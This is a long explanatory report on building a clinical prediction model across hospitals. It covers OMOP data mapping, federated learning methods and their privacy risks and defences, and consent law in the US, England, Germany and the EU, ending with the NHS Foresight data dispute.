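Shriners Children's, a system of more than 22 children's hospitals in North America, built its research database around 2015 using an early version of OMOP. Marteau, Hornback and colleagues moved the database to version 5.4 and described the work in *An AI Implementation Science Study to Improve Trustworthy Data in a Large Healthcare System* (2025). The newer version has more fields, some of which stayed blank, and some entries were in the wrong table, such as observations filed among the procedures. The share of automated quality checks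 that the database passed still rose from 84.8% to 88.9%. These checks help find structural errors, but a high score is weak evidence that the records describe patients correctly.

The team also compared the hospitals' old and new procedure codes. American hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in 2015, and a common data model should give equivalent codes the same OMOP code. Only about half of the ICD-9 procedure codes shared a mapping with any ICD-10 code. The same operation could therefore have different OMOP codes in 2014 and 2016, and a clinical AI model trained on the older codes might miss it in newer records. Part of the mismatch is probably unavoidable, because ICD-10 describes procedures in much finer detail and many old codes have no single successor.

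### Nine teams, nine groups of patients

Even when the tables and codes match, researchers have to decide who counts as having a disease. In *Reproducible variability*, Ostropolets, Albogami and colleagues (2023) tested how much this decision matters. They chose a published study of people with type 2 diabetes and chronic lung disease who had started a GLP-1 receptor agonist, a type of diabetes drug. With the study's original author, they wrote a reference program to select these patients, and it found 6,196 in a large US database of insurance claims.

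Nine teams then spent a day trying to write the same selection from the published description. Every team had someone who knew OMOP well and a clinical or epidemiological expert. They used the same software and received ready-made lists of codes for the diseases and drugs, so only the logic of the selection could differ. The organisers ran all nine versions on the same database.

The teams' groups ranged from 2,159 to 63,619 patients. Ostropolets and colleagues measured agreement as

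agreement = patients in both groups / patients in either group

The median agreement with the reference group was 9.4%, and the best team reached 35.4%. One team had no patients in common with the reference group. Agreement is the number of patients in both groups divided by the number in either. For example, a team that found 6,000 patients, 1,050 of them in the reference group, would score 9.4% because the two groups together would contain 11,146 people. That team would have found only about one in six of the right patients. But the measure heavily penalizes very large groups. The group of 63,619 could not have scored above 9.7% even if it had included every patient in the reference group.

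Most of the trouble came from ambiguous wording that is easy to miss until someone has to program it. The study required one hospital stay or two outpatient visits "with" diabetes and lung disease in the previous year, based on diagnoses or dispensed drugs. Some teams counted a lung drug without a diagnosis. One team required both diseases to appear at the same visit. Teams also disagreed about whether the previous year included the day the patient started the new drug. On average, a team matched the reference on only four of the ten criteria.

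The teams worked on one complicated definition for a single day, so the figures may not apply to simpler studies. But the teams were unusually well qualified, and they did not have to choose the codes themselves, which would have added more disagreement. The kidney team should expect similar problems. "Reduced kidney function" could mean one abnormal creatinine result or two at least three months apart. "Kidney failure" could mean a diagnosis code, a first dialysis session or a transplant. If each hospital interprets these phrases for itself, the three will train the model on different kinds of patient.

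Ostropolets and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the program that selected their patients, not just a description in words. Other hospitals that use the same common data model can then run the same selection.

### Mapping the records or skipping the mapping

Mapping lets hospitals share a program, though the program sometimes needs changes. Rojas and colleagues used one script to test a model in eight health systems that had converted their records to CLIF. In *Using the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Common Data Model*, Rashan, Püttmann and colleagues (2025) found it harder to share a program between two intensive-care databases in OMOP, although both had passed OHDSI's quality checks. One database covered 74 Dutch units and the other 186 units in Africa and Asia, with about 391,000 admissions in total.

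The researchers wrote a script for the African and Asian database, but it did not work unchanged on the Dutch one. The two databases sometimes used different codes for the same item or kept a patient's existing illnesses in different tables. They also ran on database systems with different versions of the query language. The team translated the queries automatically and added a settings file listing each database's codes and tables. The shared analysis then ran at both. The program still had to be fitted to each site, but the common model had reduced that work to a list that people could read and correct.

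That visibility is the other advantage of mapping. If someone at the hospital abroad has matched P-GLUC to the wrong LOINC code, a colleague can find the line, fix it and rerun the analysis. Kohler and colleagues publish their mappings openly for the same reason.

Mapping takes skilled people a long time and can discard detail that a model could have used. One alternative is to train the model directly on the hospital's original codes. Another is to write each record out as text, such as "glucose 5.5 mmol/L" or "heart failure, class IIIb", and have a language model turn the text into a list of numbers for prediction. Luo and Li cite work by Hegselmann and colleagues (2025) on this second approach. In principle, a language model could recognise that two hospitals' different labels mean the same test, and the text would keep the "b" in "IIIb". The model would still have to learn that 5.5 mmol/L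 and 99 mg/dL are the same amount of glucose.

Marteau and colleagues directly compared original and mapped codes. They trained models to identify which patients with a rare facial condition also had a psychiatric diagnosis, using the patients' other diagnoses and procedures. The average AUROC was 0.713 with the original codes and 0.700 with OMOP codes. Merging OMOP codes into broader groups lowered performance further, which suggests that the models had been using some of the lost detail.

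The first difference is too small to count against mapping, but mapping didn't improve the models either, at least for this one condition in one health system. The researchers did not try the models on a hospital outside the system, so the test could not show mapping's main benefit. A model trained on the code GLU has learned nothing about P-GLUC, so a new hospital with its own local codes would have to translate them before using the model. The experiment used lists of codes, so it is not evidence about language models that read records as text.

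CRISP's best model predicted death within seven days with an AUROC of 0.814, but Luo and Li did not train a version on unmapped data for comparison, so we can't tell from this result whether mapping the records affected the model's performance.

Mapping remains the safer choice for the kidney team, which needs a definition of kidney failure that all three hospitals can run and check. A model that reads text would not supply one. The team should also ask the hospitals to fill in OMOP's optional source columns, so it can later test whether the original codes and values predict kidney failure better than the mapped ones.

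## How can a model be trained while the records stay in each hospital?

With a common data model and an agreed definition of kidney failure, the three hospitals can build their model by exchanging numbers instead of records. A simple question takes only one exchange, but a more complicated model takes many. The numbers can still reveal facts about patients.

### Federated analysis

When hospitals answer a federated query, the coordinator adds up their counts and averages their estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The standard method weights each estimate by 1 / (standard error)², where the standard error measures how far the estimate is likely to be off by chance. For example, if each hospital fits a logistic regression and reports its coefficient for creatinine, the coordinator can average those coefficients this way.

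| Hospital | Weight on creatinine | Standard error | Share in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 0.90 | 0.10 | 78% |
| Coastal | 0.70 | 0.20 | 19% |
| Rural | 1.60 | 0.50 | 3% |

The combined estimate is 0.88. A plain average would give 1.07, because the rural hospital's very uncertain figure would count as much as the others.

Regulators and companies already work this way. Milne and colleagues list the US Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel network, which checks the safety of medicines on the market, and TriNetX, a commercial network for designing and running trials.

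The method fails when a hospital cannot produce a usable estimate alone. The rural hospital's six cases are too few to train a neural network, which may have millions of parameters. *Clinical Research Informatics*, a survey of work from 2023, notes that federated queries had spread over the previous decade, but machine learning still required hospitals to copy their data to one place because developing a model takes much more computation.

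### Federated averaging

Federated averaging is the standard method of federated learning. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced it at Google to train models on mobile phones, whose owners' photos and messages were too private to collect. With hospitals in place of phones, one round goes as follows:

1. The coordinator sends every hospital the same model.
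2. Each hospital trains the model on its own records. It works out which way to shift each parameter to reduce the prediction errors, shifts them all slightly, and repeats this many times.
3. Each hospital sends back its new parameters and the number of records it used.
4. The coordinator averages the parameters, weighting each hospital by its share of the records, and starts the next round with the result.

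For K hospitals, the average in step 4 is

w = (n₁/n) × w₁ + (n₂/n) × w₂ + … + (n_K/n) × w_K

where w₁ is the parameter from the first hospital, n₁ is its number of records, and n is the total number of records. Suppose hospitals with 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 records return 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for one parameter. The new value is

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.65

The largest hospital has the most influence on the average. If its parameter rose by 0.1, the average would rise by 0.06, while the same change at the smallest hospital would add only 0.01. The smallest hospital got a value of 0.2 from its own patients, but it gets back the shared value of 0.65. In the kidney network, the city hospital would have 69% of the weight and the rural hospital 5%. This weighting is sensible if their patients are alike, because more records give a more precise estimate. If rural patients are different,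 the shared model will mostly describe city patients.

Federated averaging is closely related to training on pooled records. If each hospital used all its records to make a single shift per round, the two would give exactly the same result. Call the size of the shift η and the slope of the prediction error at hospital k gₖ. Then

Σ (nₖ/n) × (w − η × gₖ) = w − η × Σ (nₖ/n) × gₖ

and the sum on the right is the slope for the pooled records. But training this way takes a very large number of rounds. Federated averaging lets each hospital make many shifts before it reports back, and McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds as a result. In exchange, they gave up the guarantee that the model would match one trained on pooled data.

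Averaging also works better when the models start from the same parameters, as in step 1. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks to read handwritten digits, giving each network its own 600 images. Averaging two networks that had started from different random parameters produced a bad model, but when both had started from the same parameters, the average was much better than either network alone. Two networks can store the same pattern in different parameters, so averaging networks that started differently may lose the pattern.

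Federated averaging assumes that every hospital has the same kinds of facts about different patients. Sometimes organisations have different facts about the same patient. For example, one may have a woman's creatinine results and another her dialysis claims. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* (Shi, Li and Cai, 2026) describes a separate approach for such cases, vertical federated learning. The organisations would first have to match her records, and would face the same difficulties that OneFlorida has in linking patients without names.

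### When hospitals' patients differ

Training at each hospital shifts the model towards whatever fits that hospital's patients best, and the longer each hospital trains between rounds, the further the model shifts. Suppose high blood pressure causes most kidney failure at the rural hospital and diabetes causes most of it in the city. The two hospitals start from the same model, but the rural hospital will raise the weight on blood pressure and the city hospital will lower it. The average of the two models may suit neither group of patients, and the same thing will happen in the next round. Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018) warn in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks* that these opposing changes can slow training or prevent the model from ever settling on stable weights.

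Their method, FedProx, penalises a hospital for moving away from the shared model. Each hospital minimises

error on its own records + (μ/2) × (distance from the shared model)²

A larger μ keeps the hospital closer to the shared model. The smallest hospital in the earlier example starts its next round at 0.65, though 0.2 fits its own patients best. If its error is ½ × (w − 0.2)² and μ is 1, training will stop halfway between the two, at 0.425. If μ is 0, the penalty disappears and enough training will bring w back to 0.2.

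In tests with very uneven data, FedProx was on average 22 percentage points more accurate than federated averaging. Part of that gain may be because FedProx also uses partly finished work from slow devices, which federated averaging normally discards. The tests used general machine-learning benchmarks, so hospitals may not see the same improvement.

Momentum changes the coordinator's step instead. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, had the coordinator keep a running total, v, of the changes from earlier rounds:

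new v = β × old v + this round's average change

new model = old model + new v

The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how much the earlier rounds count. Changes to the model that reverse from one round to the next cancel out, while those that keep the same direction build up. Hsu and colleagues divided 50,000 small photographs among 100 simulated devices. In the most uneven division, where many devices had little more than one kind of picture, momentum raised accuracy from 30.1% to 76.9%. Training on all the photographs together gave 86.0%. Momentum also made the training harder to tune, because β and the size of each change have to be chosen together.

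Most of the 100 devices did not take part in any given round, so the average could change sharply depending on whose pictures were used. In a small hospital network, every site can take part in every round, so there is less variation for momentum to smooth out. Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, found no significant difference between federated averaging with and without momentum on intensive-care records from three US health systems.

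A small hospital can gain from joining even if it has little influence on the average. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) compared federated models with models that each hospital trained alone, using the records of 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals. Federated training raised AUROC by an average of 0.06 for a neural network but only 0.002 for logistic regression. Hospitals with fewer than 500 patients had most of the large gains. The rural hospital, with 300 patients, therefore has the most to gain from the kidney network, though perhaps not much if the team sticks to logistic regression.

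### What an update can reveal

A hospital calculates its update from patients' records, and sometimes the coordinator can run the calculation backwards. The simplest case is a hospital that trains a logistic regression on one patient and makes a single shift. The change in each weight is then proportional to

(predicted risk − outcome) × the patient's value

and the change in the constant, b₀, is proportional to (predicted risk − outcome) alone. The outcome is 1 if the patient's kidneys failed and 0 if they did not. Suppose the model gives a 62-year-old woman with a creatinine of 2.1 mg/dL a risk of 30%, and her kidneys failed. The results are −0.7 for the constant, −43.4 for age and −1.47 for creatinine. Dividing the second and third numbers by the first gives 62 and 2.1, and the minus sign on the constant shows that her kidneys failed. The coordinator has reconstructed her record without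 ever receiving it.

Hospitals normally train on many patients and adjust the model's weights many times, which mixes the patients' values together, but some details can survive. McMahan and colleagues point out that if a phone's model has a separate weight for each word, the weights that change can show exactly which words the owner typed. A clinical model with a weight for each diagnosis code has the same weakness. If the weight for a rare disease changes in the rural hospital's update, a patient there probably has that disease. McMahan and colleagues think image networks are harder to attack, because their updates blend many pictures, but say attacks are still possible.

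An attacker may only want to know whether a particular person was in the training data, which is called membership inference. A model often fits the patients it was trained on slightly better than others. Someone who already has a woman's record can test the model on it before and after a hospital's training, and a sharp fall in the error suggests that the hospital used her record. If the study covers only people with HIV, her inclusion discloses her diagnosis. The other hospitals can attempt membership inference because they receive the combined model after every round. Anyone who obtains the finished model can also attempt it.

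A dishonest participant can make the leak worse. Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) warn in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* that someone could send an update designed to make the model memorise more about the training data, then extract what it has memorised.

### Secure aggregation and differential privacy

Secure aggregation lets the coordinator compute the total without seeing any hospital's contribution. In one common design, every pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its contribution and the other subtracts, so the random numbers cancel in the total. The coordinator would therefore get the average of 0.65 without seeing the three contributions that add up to it, 0.02, 0.15 and 0.48.

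| Hospital | Contribution | Secret numbers | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 records | 0.02 | + 5.31 + 2.07 | 7.40 |
| 30,000 records | 0.15 | − 5.31 + 8.40 | 3.24 |
| 60,000 records | 0.48 | − 2.07 − 8.40 | −9.99 |

The numbers sent still add up to 0.65, because every secret number appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Accuracy therefore drops only slightly, from rounding. The method requires extra messages and computing. If a hospital loses its connection during a round, its secret numbers no longer cancel, and the others need a way to remove them.

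Secure aggregation does not limit what the total reveals. In a network of three, two hospitals could subtract their own contributions from the total and work out the third's.

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one patient from the total or from the finished model. The training software caps how far any patient can move the update, then adds enough random noise to hide a change of that size. In its basic form, it guarantees that for any result

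probability with the patient's record ≤ e^ε × probability without it

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a woman is in the data. With an ε of 0.1, nothing in the result can justify raising that to more than 52.5%. With an ε of 1 the limit is 73%, and with an ε of 5 it is over 99%, which is hardly any protection. Each round of training also uses up some of the protection. By the simplest accounting, ten rounds with an ε of 0.1 add up to an ε of 1.

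The noise makes the model less accurate, and the loss is greatest where data are scarce. One patient makes up 1/300 of the rural hospital's average but only 1/4,000 of the city hospital's, so if each hospital protects its own update, the rural average needs about 13 times as much noise. Weights for rare diseases also lose more accuracy because they depend on few patients. This is a serious drawback because small hospitals and rare diseases are two of the main reasons for pooling records. Combining noise with secure aggregation reduces the loss. Because secure aggregation hides the separate updates, each hospital can add only part of the noise, and the total still contains enough to protect everyone.

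The accuracy a model loses under differential privacy depends on ε and on the data. Shi and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment on brain scans from 13 institutions, in which differential privacy reduced accuracy but the model still performed adequately. Of the 68 cancer-imaging studies in their review, only 10.3% used differential privacy, and 52.9% had no protection beyond keeping the data local.

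### Real and simulated networks

Most published studies of federated learning in healthcare did not send a model between hospitals. Researchers often split a dataset already in one place and treat each part as a hospital. This tests the algorithm but not whether hospitals can agree on terms or get the software through their firewalls.

Santos and Keane (2026), in *Federated Learning Authenticity Standard for Healthcare*, want every paper to state its level on a scale from 0 to 5. On this scale, real federation begins at level 3, where separate institutions keep their own data and share only model updates. They cite a 2024 systematic review, *Federated machine learning in healthcare*, which found that only 5.2% of studies involved real clinical application. Shi and colleagues more recently put the figure for cancer imaging at 8.8% (six of 68 studies). *Federated learning for cardiovascular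 disease prediction*, a 2026 review, reports that nine of 22 studies used real multi-site data. Using multi-site data is a looser test, because researchers can collect several hospitals' data in one place and simulate the network.

EXAM was an early exception. Twenty institutions trained it during the COVID-19 pandemic to predict how much oxygen a patient would need. Flores, Dayan and colleagues reported the project in January 2021 in *Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients*. EXAM combined chest X-rays with EHR data, so it is closer to the kidney model than projects that use only scans are.

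Pati and colleagues' study, known as FeTS, was larger. The team trained a model to outline glioblastoma on MRI scans. Glioblastoma is an aggressive brain tumour that affects about 3 in 100,000 people. The study included 6,314 patients from 71 sites, but only 49 of those sites trained the model over the network. The team built a starting model from already public scans from another 16 sites, and the remaining six sites only tested the result.

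The team measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the volume shared by the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two volumes. A perfect match scores 1. At the six test-only sites, the final model scored 27% higher than the starting model on the tumour core, which matters most to surgeons, and 16% higher on the whole tumour. (The abstract gives 23% for the whole tumour, but the results section gives 16% for both the training sites and the test-only sites.)

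The starting model was trained on scans from just 231 patients, so the comparison mainly shows the benefit of more data. It doesn't show whether federated training is better or worse than pooling. The benefit also levelled off. An intermediate model trained on scans from 2,471 patients at 35 sites was not significantly worse than the final one on scans from sites outside the training network.

A newer deployment resembles the kidney project much more closely. In *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models*, Theophanous, Lønne and colleagues (2026) used ordinary clinical facts such as age, sex and tumour size to predict how patients with anal cancer would fare after treatment. The atomCAT consortium of cancer centres in Europe and Australia trained the models on data from 1,428 patients at fourteen centres and tested them on data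 from 277 patients at two others.

The models use Cox regression, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the rate of an event. The centres repeatedly sent their coefficients to a central server, which combined them until the combined values stopped changing. For Cox models, the federated method gives the same answer as an analysis of pooled records, apart from small numerical differences.

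The team measured ranking with the c-index, a version of the AUROC for outcomes over time. At the two test centres, the models scored 0.72 for survival, 0.75 for control of the original tumour and nearby disease, and 0.79 for avoiding distant spread. Models trained on 210 patients from a single centre scored 0.60, 0.70 and 0.62, which is substantially lower for survival and distant spread. But the team tried only one centre, and 210 patients are few for a model with this many factors, so a model trained at a larger hospital alone might have come closer to the first set of scores.

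### Agreements, staff and computers

A federated project avoids transferring records, but the hospitals still have to agree on who may take part and under what rules, which can be slow. *Blockchain technology for secure and efficient nephrology data management* (Evans, Özyilmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a consortium of kidney-disease trials in which one data-sharing agreement took two years to get from a verbal promise to a signature, and the data arrived 12 months after that.

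In atomCAT, each centre had to show the coordinator that it had approval to use its patients' data. In FeTS, the hospitals' information-security officers interviewed the organisers, who let them inspect the software's source code. Santos and Keane conclude that real federation differs from simulated federation more in governance and networks than in algorithms.

Each hospital also needs people to install the software, prepare the data and fix failed connections. The FeTS organisers found a technical lead at each site, wrote a detailed guide to marking tumours and held training sessions. They still had to handle many emails and calls, and they describe this effort as a "huge roadblock" for future projects unless better tools take over some of the work. The need for local staff is also a main reason OneFlorida estimated that a federated design would cost its partners so much more.

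The computers at each site can be fairly modest. For *Federated Learning for Thyroid Ultrasound Image Analysis to Protect Personal Information* (2021), six Korean institutions each used a machine with a four-core processor, 16 GB of memory and one graphics card. In FeTS, 88% of sites used a dedicated workstation. The kidney team's logistic regression would run on an ordinary laptop.

### Finding errors in records that outsiders cannot see

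One of the FeTS hospitals, Site 48, had outlined some of its 46 patients' tumours wrongly. The organisers monitored the model's overall score during training, but such a small site hardly affected it. They found the problem only after training, when they compared scores by site and saw that Site 48's were unusually low. The shared model had kept improving, probably because the site was so small. No one knows how much better the model would have been without the faulty outlines. The same mistakes at a hospital with 60% of the weight could harm the model far more.

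Pati and colleagues recommend automatic alerts when the model performs badly at one site. Secure aggregation removes another way to spot a problem, because the coordinator can no longer see when one hospital's update looks odd.

Local staff can check a strange value against the patient's file, which a researcher with a de-identified copy usually cannot do. Theophanous and colleagues found this easier than checking records in a central database. Each atomCAT centre spot-checked its data against a shared dictionary that defined every item. But the federated software did not yet offer more advanced methods for handling missing data, so two centres that lacked some tumour volumes had to fill the gaps with a typical value from the other centres.

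The kidney team can catch some errors with a federated query before it starts training. If two hospitals report a median creatinine of about 1.2 and the third reports 106, the third has probably left its results in µmol/L. But if a hospital files a tenth of its dialysis sessions under the wrong code, its totals may look normal. Someone at that hospital would have to read a sample of the records to find the mistake.

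## On what legal basis are records used, and can patients refuse?

Hospitals need legal permission to use patients' records for research, whether they copy the records into a pool or only run a query on their own computers. Sometimes the patient gives that permission, but more often it comes from an ethics board, a privacy law or a government order, and the patient may never hear about it.

### Five routes to a record

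Suppose the three hospitals want to use the records of their 5,800 kidney patients. They could do so in five ways.

| Route | What the hospitals do | Can a patient refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific consent | Ask each patient to agree to the kidney study | Yes, by not signing |
| Broad consent | Use a form in which patients agreed to future medical research in general | Yes, by not signing or by withdrawing later |
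| Ethics-board waiver | Persuade a board that the risk is low and that asking everyone is impracticable | Usually not |
| De-identification | Remove enough detail that privacy law no longer covers the data | Usually not |
| Statutory permission with an opt-out | Use the records under a law, leaving out people who have objected | Yes, but the patient has to act first |

Patients learn the most about a study when they give specific consent, but this consent is hard to obtain for old records. Staff would have to trace 5,800 people, and those whose kidneys failed are more likely to have died, so the study would lose many of its most important cases. Broad consent avoids the tracing because patients sign once, during ordinary care, but they agree to studies that nobody has thought of yet.

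The other three routes let researchers use records without asking patients for consent. A waiver depends on the judgment of a few board members. De-identification depends on how much detail the hospital removes, and a model may need that detail. Patients can use an opt-out only if they know it exists.

### The United States

Two sets of federal rules apply. HIPAA binds hospitals, insurers and most doctors, whoever pays for the research. The Common Rule, a set of ethics regulations, covers research on people when a federal agency funds it or carries it out.

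Under HIPAA, a patient gives specific consent by signing an authorisation that describes the information, the recipients and the purpose. She can revoke it in writing, but researchers may keep using data they already have if the study's integrity depends on it.

An ethics board can waive the authorisation if the study poses minimal risk to privacy and could not practicably go ahead without the waiver or without identifiable records. The Common Rule has a similar test and also requires that the waiver not harm patients' rights or welfare. A board would probably accept that tracing 5,800 former patients is impracticable, but it should be harder to persuade if the team wants the records of 30 people who will all visit the clinic next month.

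De-identified data fall outside both sets of rules. To de-identify records, a hospital can remove all 18 types of identifier that HIPAA lists, including exact dates, or ask a statistical expert to certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. The kidney team could still use records without exact dates if the hospital replaced each date with the number of days since the patient's first creatinine test. OneFlorida's limited data set keeps real dates, so it does not qualify as de-identified. The totals a hospital sends in response to a federated query normally contain no identifiers.

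The Common Rule also allows hospitals to ask patients for broad consent. If a patient refuses, a review board can't later waive her consent for the same kind of use, though it could have if the hospital had never asked. This protects patients who refuse but gives hospitals a reason not to ask. The rule also exempts much research on records that HIPAA already covers.

Neither set of rules gives patients a general right to opt out of research conducted under a waiver or with de-identified data, but a hospital can choose to offer an opt-out.

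### England

Doctors in England owe patients a duty of confidentiality under the common law. A hospital needs the patient's consent or another legal basis to pass identifiable records to researchers. The usual alternative to consent is section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006, which lets the Health Research Authority lift the duty for a particular study after advice from the independent Confidentiality Advisory Group. Data protection law also applies, but it does not usually require consent for research by a public body.

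The National Data Opt-Out, which began in 2018, lets people stop the NHS from using their confidential information for research and planning. It normally applies to studies under section 251. It does not apply if the patient has agreed to a particular study, a law requires the disclosure, or the NHS treats the data as anonymous. Patients have to register a separate Type 1 opt-out with their GP practice to stop it from sending their records elsewhere for purposes other than care.

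Whether a project is classed as research or service evaluation can therefore determine whether a patient's opt-out applies. NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), the minutes of a meeting on 5 June 2025, records a request from a Leeds hospital group to study deaths after a heart-valve procedure. The application described the work as research, but NHS England's assessment form described it as "service evaluation". On the basis that it was service evaluation, the team had not sought ethics review and did not plan to apply opt-outs. The advisers did not support the application and asked NHS England to decide which classification was correct, because research under section 251 might require both ethics review and opt-outs.

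Patients also can't use the National Data Opt-Out to block only a company they distrust. According to *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt* (Stanciuc, 2026), the minister James Frith told MPs in September 2026 that roughly 60,000 more people had opted out in four months, and he blamed distrust of Palantir. That is about 0.1% of England's population, and the link to Palantir is the minister's own interpretation. If he is right, medical studies are losing patients' records because of a contractor that may have nothing to do with those studies.

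### Germany

German university hospitals use a common broad-consent form, which the country's data protection authorities accepted in 2020. A patient who signs it lets the hospital collect her data for research for five years and lets researchers use that data for 30 years. Separate sections cover blood and tissue samples, health-insurance data and permission to contact her again. She can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Since 2024, a federal law has also allowed hospitals to use records they already hold for some research without patients' consent.

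Withdrawal matters more when consent lasts a long time, and it is more complicated in a federated network. The hospitals store each patient's choices as structured data alongside her record. When a query arrives, the program first selects the patients whose consent covers that use, so a query on Tuesday excludes a woman who withdrew on Monday, and no one has to tell the other hospitals.

A patient's record is harder to delete once the hospital has sent a coded copy to a study, because someone has to convert her name into the study's code and tell the researchers to delete that row. German hospitals normally give this task to a trusted third party that keeps the list of names and codes away from the researchers. If she has been treated at two hospitals, the hospitals also have to know that their records belong to the same woman, which again raises the problem of linking patients without names.

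Withdrawing can itself reveal a patient's diagnosis. Suppose the city hospital reports 120 cases of kidney failure on Monday and 119 on Tuesday, after one woman has withdrawn. Anyone who knows she withdrew and sees both totals can infer that she had kidney failure. A network can reduce this risk by rounding its counts or by updating them only after several changes.

### The European Health Data Space

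Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* of 11 February 2025, the European Union is introducing rules in all member states that allow secondary use of health records unless patients opt out. According to the European Parliament's *European Health Data Space*, permitted uses include research, innovation, policy-making, patient safety, official statistics, and training and testing algorithms, including AI systems.

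If the kidney team's hospitals were in the EU, the team would apply to the national health data access body for its permit. The application would have to explain the purpose and why the team needs each kind of data. The access body would normally have three months to decide on a complete application and could extend that by another three. It would provide anonymous data unless the purpose required coded individual records. Only anonymous results could leave the secure environment. The Regulation forbids some uses outright, such as setting insurance premiums or advertising to patients.

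People can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds. But an opt-out applies only to permits that an access body issues afterwards. If the kidney team got its permit in May and a patient opted out in June, the team could keep using her record until the permit ended, which could be ten years later.

According to the Council of the European Union, the 2024 political agreement allows national law to override an opt-out for certain public purposes and for important public-interest research by public bodies or those working for them. These exceptions must be proportionate. A patient's right to refuse could therefore be stronger in one country than in another.

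Drug companies and other industry groups opposed an opt-out while the law was being negotiated. They warned that it could cause "scientific damage", according to Citeline's *EU Health Data Access Proposal Should Not Include Opt-Out Model, Pharma Says*. Patient representatives accepted the opt-out but worried that the rules would differ between countries. In *Opt-out from secondary use under the EHDS Regulation* (2025), a paper from the European biobank network BBMRI-ERIC, they call for countries to apply it similarly.

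The practical rules are still taking shape. In June 2026 an EU-backed project of national health authorities published TEHDAS2's *D8.1 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out* (2026). The main dates are:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | The Regulation enters into force |
| March 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission's main detailed rules |
| March 2029 | Secondary use begins for most kinds of data, including EHRs |
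| March 2031 | Secondary use extends to the remaining kinds, such as genomic data |
| March 2035 | Countries outside the EU can apply to join the secondary-use network |

Some public information is already unclear about how the system works. In a leaflet, SPMS (2025), the Portuguese health ministry's shared-services body, tells citizens that researchers may use their data "with their consent". Under the Regulation, researchers may use the data unless the person objects. A patient who believed the leaflet would wait to be asked for consent, although no one is required to ask.

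### Foresight: a Covid dataset and an AI model

A dispute arose in England after researchers at University College London and King's College London trained a model called Foresight on de-identified NHS records from about 57 million people. Many doctors and patients had understood the permission to use those records more narrowly. Foresight treats a patient's history as a sequence of events, such as a diagnosis, a prescription and a hospital admission, and learns to predict the next one, much as a chatbot learns to predict the next word.

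NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* lists over 10 billion events of more than 40,000 types, recorded between November 2018 and December 2023, but the research team's slides, *Foresight-SDE*, give 13 billion events and 51 million patients.

Some of the data came from GP practices. Early in the pandemic, the government directed the NHS to collect coded GP histories for Covid-19 purposes only. The NHS body that then held the data made an agreement with a group of universities to study Covid-19 and heart disease. The British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of the charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), led the programme. Foresight joined it as project CCU078, under the title "a generative artificial intelligence model of patient trajectories across the COVID-19 pandemic".

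#### The GPs' objection and the pause

The project became widely known in May 2025, when the research partners announced it. The joint IT committee of the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) then objected that no one had told it about this use of GP data. According to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025), the committee asked NHS England to pause the project and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator.

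GPs had a legal as well as a professional interest because a GP practice is a data controller, the organisation that decides how personal data are used and is legally responsible for that use. The college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, argued in a statement from RCGP (2025) that patients must be able to trust that no one will use their data beyond the permission they gave.

NHS England paused Foresight on 29 May 2025, and the pause became public on 4 June. NHS England's data protection officer began a review. NHS England had also told the researchers that they could not start new projects under the same agreement, and it sent projects already in the queue to its independent advisers.

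#### The case for the project

NHS England and the researchers had a substantial defence. The records contained no names or addresses. The data and the model stayed inside NHS England's secure data environment, and staff had to check any results before releasing them. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power but could not see the data or the model. Members of the public had helped review the project.

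The researchers also had a scientific reason for using everyone's records. Their lead, Chris Tomlinson, told Medical Device Network that a model meant for all patients must be trained on data from all kinds of patients, including minorities and people with rare diseases. The British Heart Foundation's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* adds that earlier warnings of heart attacks and strokes could help doctors prevent them. Using the whole population's records does not guarantee the "unbiased predictions" promised on that page, because the records still reflect who gets a diagnosis.

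On approval, the two sides were partly describing different things. NHS England pointed out that a GP advisory group had reviewed the agreement. The health minister Baroness Merron confirmed this, but she also told Parliament, in Merron (2025), *Medical Records*, that neither of the NHS's independent data advisory groups had reviewed the individual projects. The programme's own board approved them instead. In another answer, Merron (2025), *NHS*, she said that NHS England had a representative on that board, whose approval every project needed. So the GP advisory group had reviewed the general agreement, in June 2020 and July 2021, but not a plan to train a generative model.

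#### The complaints

In July 2025 the privacy campaign group medConfidential sent its concerns to the ICO, which the group says was already looking into a complaint from the BMA. medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025) makes three main arguments.

The first concerns purpose. Foresight began in 2023, when the emergency rules were ending, and its publicity promised predictions of heart attacks and new diagnoses in general. The researchers maintained that it was a Covid project, and the British Heart Foundation's page describes its scope as "currently restricted to COVID-related research". That restriction was loose. Merron's list of projects under the agreement includes one on cardiac rehabilitation after valve surgery and another on fatty liver disease, each with Covid-19 in the title. Researchers can study how the pandemic affected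 almost any illness, so "Covid only" excluded less than many patients probably assumed.

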